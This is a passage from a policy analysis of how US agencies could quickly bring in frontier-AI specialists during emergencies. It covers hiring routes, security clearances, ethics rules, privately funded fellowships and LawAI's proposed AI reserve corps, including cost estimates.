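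Her employer cannot lend her to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, because the Act excludes for-profit employers, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. She could move to a non-profit tester such as METR, but she would have to work there for 90 days before it could lend her.

CAISI could appoint her as an expert, whoever employs her. But its own staff already test models, so its reviewers might refuse to let her do the testing. They could more easily approve her advising on further training, since no CAISI team specialises in large training runs. This route is therefore better for bringing in rare skills than for meeting the more common need for extra people to run tests.

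Schedule A has a category for critical hiring needs that would let her do both parts. Those appointments last 30 days and can be extended once for another 30, so she would have to leave a month early. A better fit is the category for scientific and technical experts who work on a temporary, as-needed basis. It doesn't bar her from doing the work of regular employees, though CAISI would have to describe her role as consultation. Tech Force would keep her for at least a year, far longer than CAISI needs.

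She would then need a security clearance if the investigation involved classified intelligence. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to specially restricted intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more, because investigators interview relatives, colleagues and neighbours. An interim clearance could save several months, but some agencies let interim holders do so little that it hardly helps. Past drug use might also delay her clearance or disqualify her, depending on the agency.

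Even if hiring and clearance had run side by side and taken six months, an engineer whom an agency approached on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview would have started in about October. That would have been four months after the June order on testing and long after the urgent work.

Her shares are the last obstacle. CAISI could designate her a "special government employee", a status for people who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year. She could then draw a government salary and keep her company one. However, she still could not take part in anything that would directly and predictably affect her own or her employer's finances. Investigating the theft of a rival's model might well do so, and an ethics lawyer would have to decide whether it did or arrange a waiver. The conflict would be clearest if the stolen model were her own company's, which is also the model she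 would know most about.

The Justice Department's opinion offers her limited reassurance because it considered a large, publicly traded company, did not address start-ups, and assumed that the employee would avoid matters affecting her company. Avoiding those matters would barely restrict an engineer modernising a benefits system, but it could rule out much of the work the government wants a frontier-model specialist to do.

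Her company could instead supply her under a contract, and most of the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees would then not apply to her. CAISI could place an order within weeks if it already had a suitable contract, but otherwise choosing a supplier could take far longer than the emergency lasted.

### Fellowships with private money

Non-profit groups can remove some of these obstacles for people who don't work at companies. A charitable foundation can fund a university or non-profit, which lends a specialist to an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and keeps paying the salary, so the government pays little or nothing.

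The NobleReach Foundation, the Tech Force partner that Gupta heads, had placed nearly 50 science, technology and business graduates in yearlong public posts by December 2025, according to Fortune. Programmes like this one and Horizon's are small, but they match each person to an office, which OPM has struggled to do for hundreds of people at once.

A fellowship meant for rapid response would need its agreements in place beforehand. An agency can certify a non-profit to lend staff only when it has a particular candidate, but the certification is then permanent and other agencies may accept it. A foundation could pay for one ordinary placement from each useful organisation now, so that the next one can be arranged faster. Fellows would also need security clearances in advance. Even then, the organisation lending an employee can withdraw them at any time, including during a crisis.

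Private funding for fellows creates its own conflict of interest. A foundation that pays for fellows in an AI office may also campaign on AI policy, and officials could come to rely on people who share its views. The usual ethics rules cover fellows on loan, but they work better for identifying financial stakes than shared opinions. Agencies can reduce the risk by choosing the fellows and assigning their work themselves, and by publishing who funds them.

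### The case for a reserve

LawAI proposes a national AI reserve corps to do this preparation on a larger scale. Members would keep their jobs in companies, universities and non-profits. The government would hire and clear them in advance, train them together perhaps twice a year, and call them up in an emergency. They would serve as special government employees, with job protection like that of military reservists.

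LawAI supports the reserve partly because paying hundreds of specialists competitive salaries all year would be far too expensive when the government might need them for only a few weeks. Reservists would also keep their knowledge current at their employers' expense by continuing to work at the frontier, and the government could change the mix of specialists as the risks change.

A rough calculation suggests that a reserve would be much cheaper than permanent posts, even with an office to run it. At the ordinary federal pay ceiling of $195,200 a year, a working day costs about $750. Training 200 reservists for six days a year would therefore cost $900,000 in pay. Their first Top Secret clearances, which start at just over $5,000 each, would cost at least $1 million. Calling all of them up for 30 working days would add $4.5 million. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, 200 permanent posts would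 cost $70 million every year.

The corps is one of LawAI's six recommendations. The table applies each to the engineer above.

| Recommendation | What it could change for her |
|---|---|
| List the AI security experts agencies already have | CAISI might find someone suitable in another agency |
| Create a reserve corps | She would finish hiring, clearance and most ethics checks before the theft |
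| Make more use of contracts | Her company could supply her under an agreement already in place |
| Widen hiring authorities | One route would accept company staff and allow any necessary work |
| Reform clearances | She could start sooner, under more consistent rules on past drug use |
| Build the capacity to hire | Recruiters would recognise her experience even without an advanced degree |

LawAI thinks only the reserve might be enough on its own. Several agencies could run it, but each has drawbacks. The White House has prestige, but its programmes are especially vulnerable when an administration's priorities change. CAISI has the expertise but is already overstretched. The Department of Homeland Security has run emergency reserves before, but researchers at frontier companies told LawAI they would be less likely to join a programme there.

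The plan's main weakness is that the government and reservists' employers would need them at the same time. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in a widely used model, its developer would want its best engineers to stay. Job protection would let them serve without losing their jobs, but it would not make them willing to go. If many reservists came from the same few companies, one incident could create conflicts of interest for a large part of the corps.

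LawAI suggests information barriers and case-by-case waivers. These would work better if the office running the reserve recruited several people for each skill from different employers and agreed in advance who would replace whom.

### What permanent staff would still have to do

A reserve cannot supply institutional memory. A reservist who arrives on the first day of a crisis may know how engineers train a model, but not which tests CAISI ran on the previous version, why it abandoned one of them, or whom to call at the National Nuclear Security Administration. Joint exercises would help, but six days a year cannot replace working together regularly.

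The government also needs employees who can judge reservists' recommendations. LawAI points out that federal guidance already requires agencies to have employees who can evaluate contractors' work on critical tasks and propose alternatives. The same reasoning applies when a reservist advises the government to shut down a model and works for the main competitor of the company that developed it. An agency without its own experts could only check that advice with another reservist, who might work for another competitor.

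LawAI calls permanent capacity important and limits its proposal to emergencies. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) argues that the government must start rebuilding its own expertise now. The two positions are compatible, but money should go first to a permanent core like the 16-person checking team costed above, because a reserve needs permanent staff to direct it. A permanent team without a reserve can still handle small incidents and ask for help with large ones.

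Tech Force does not provide that core in its present form. If it hired 1,000 people a year for two-year terms, about 2,000 would serve at a time and 1,000 would leave every year. Kupor counts moves to companies as part of the programme's success. That may help recruitment, but agencies would keep losing people who had just learned how their old systems work.

LawAI recommends letting people who complete the programme take permanent posts without competing against outside applicants, preferably for three years after they finish. It also suggests sending some career officials to companies for a year or two, so that experience flows in both directions. The president could make the first change by executive order, at very little cost.

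Former Tech Force members could also join a reserve. The first will finish their two-year terms in 2028, and many will know an agency's systems and have recently held a clearance. Most will have general software and security skills, so the reserve would still need companies to lend it people who know the newest models.
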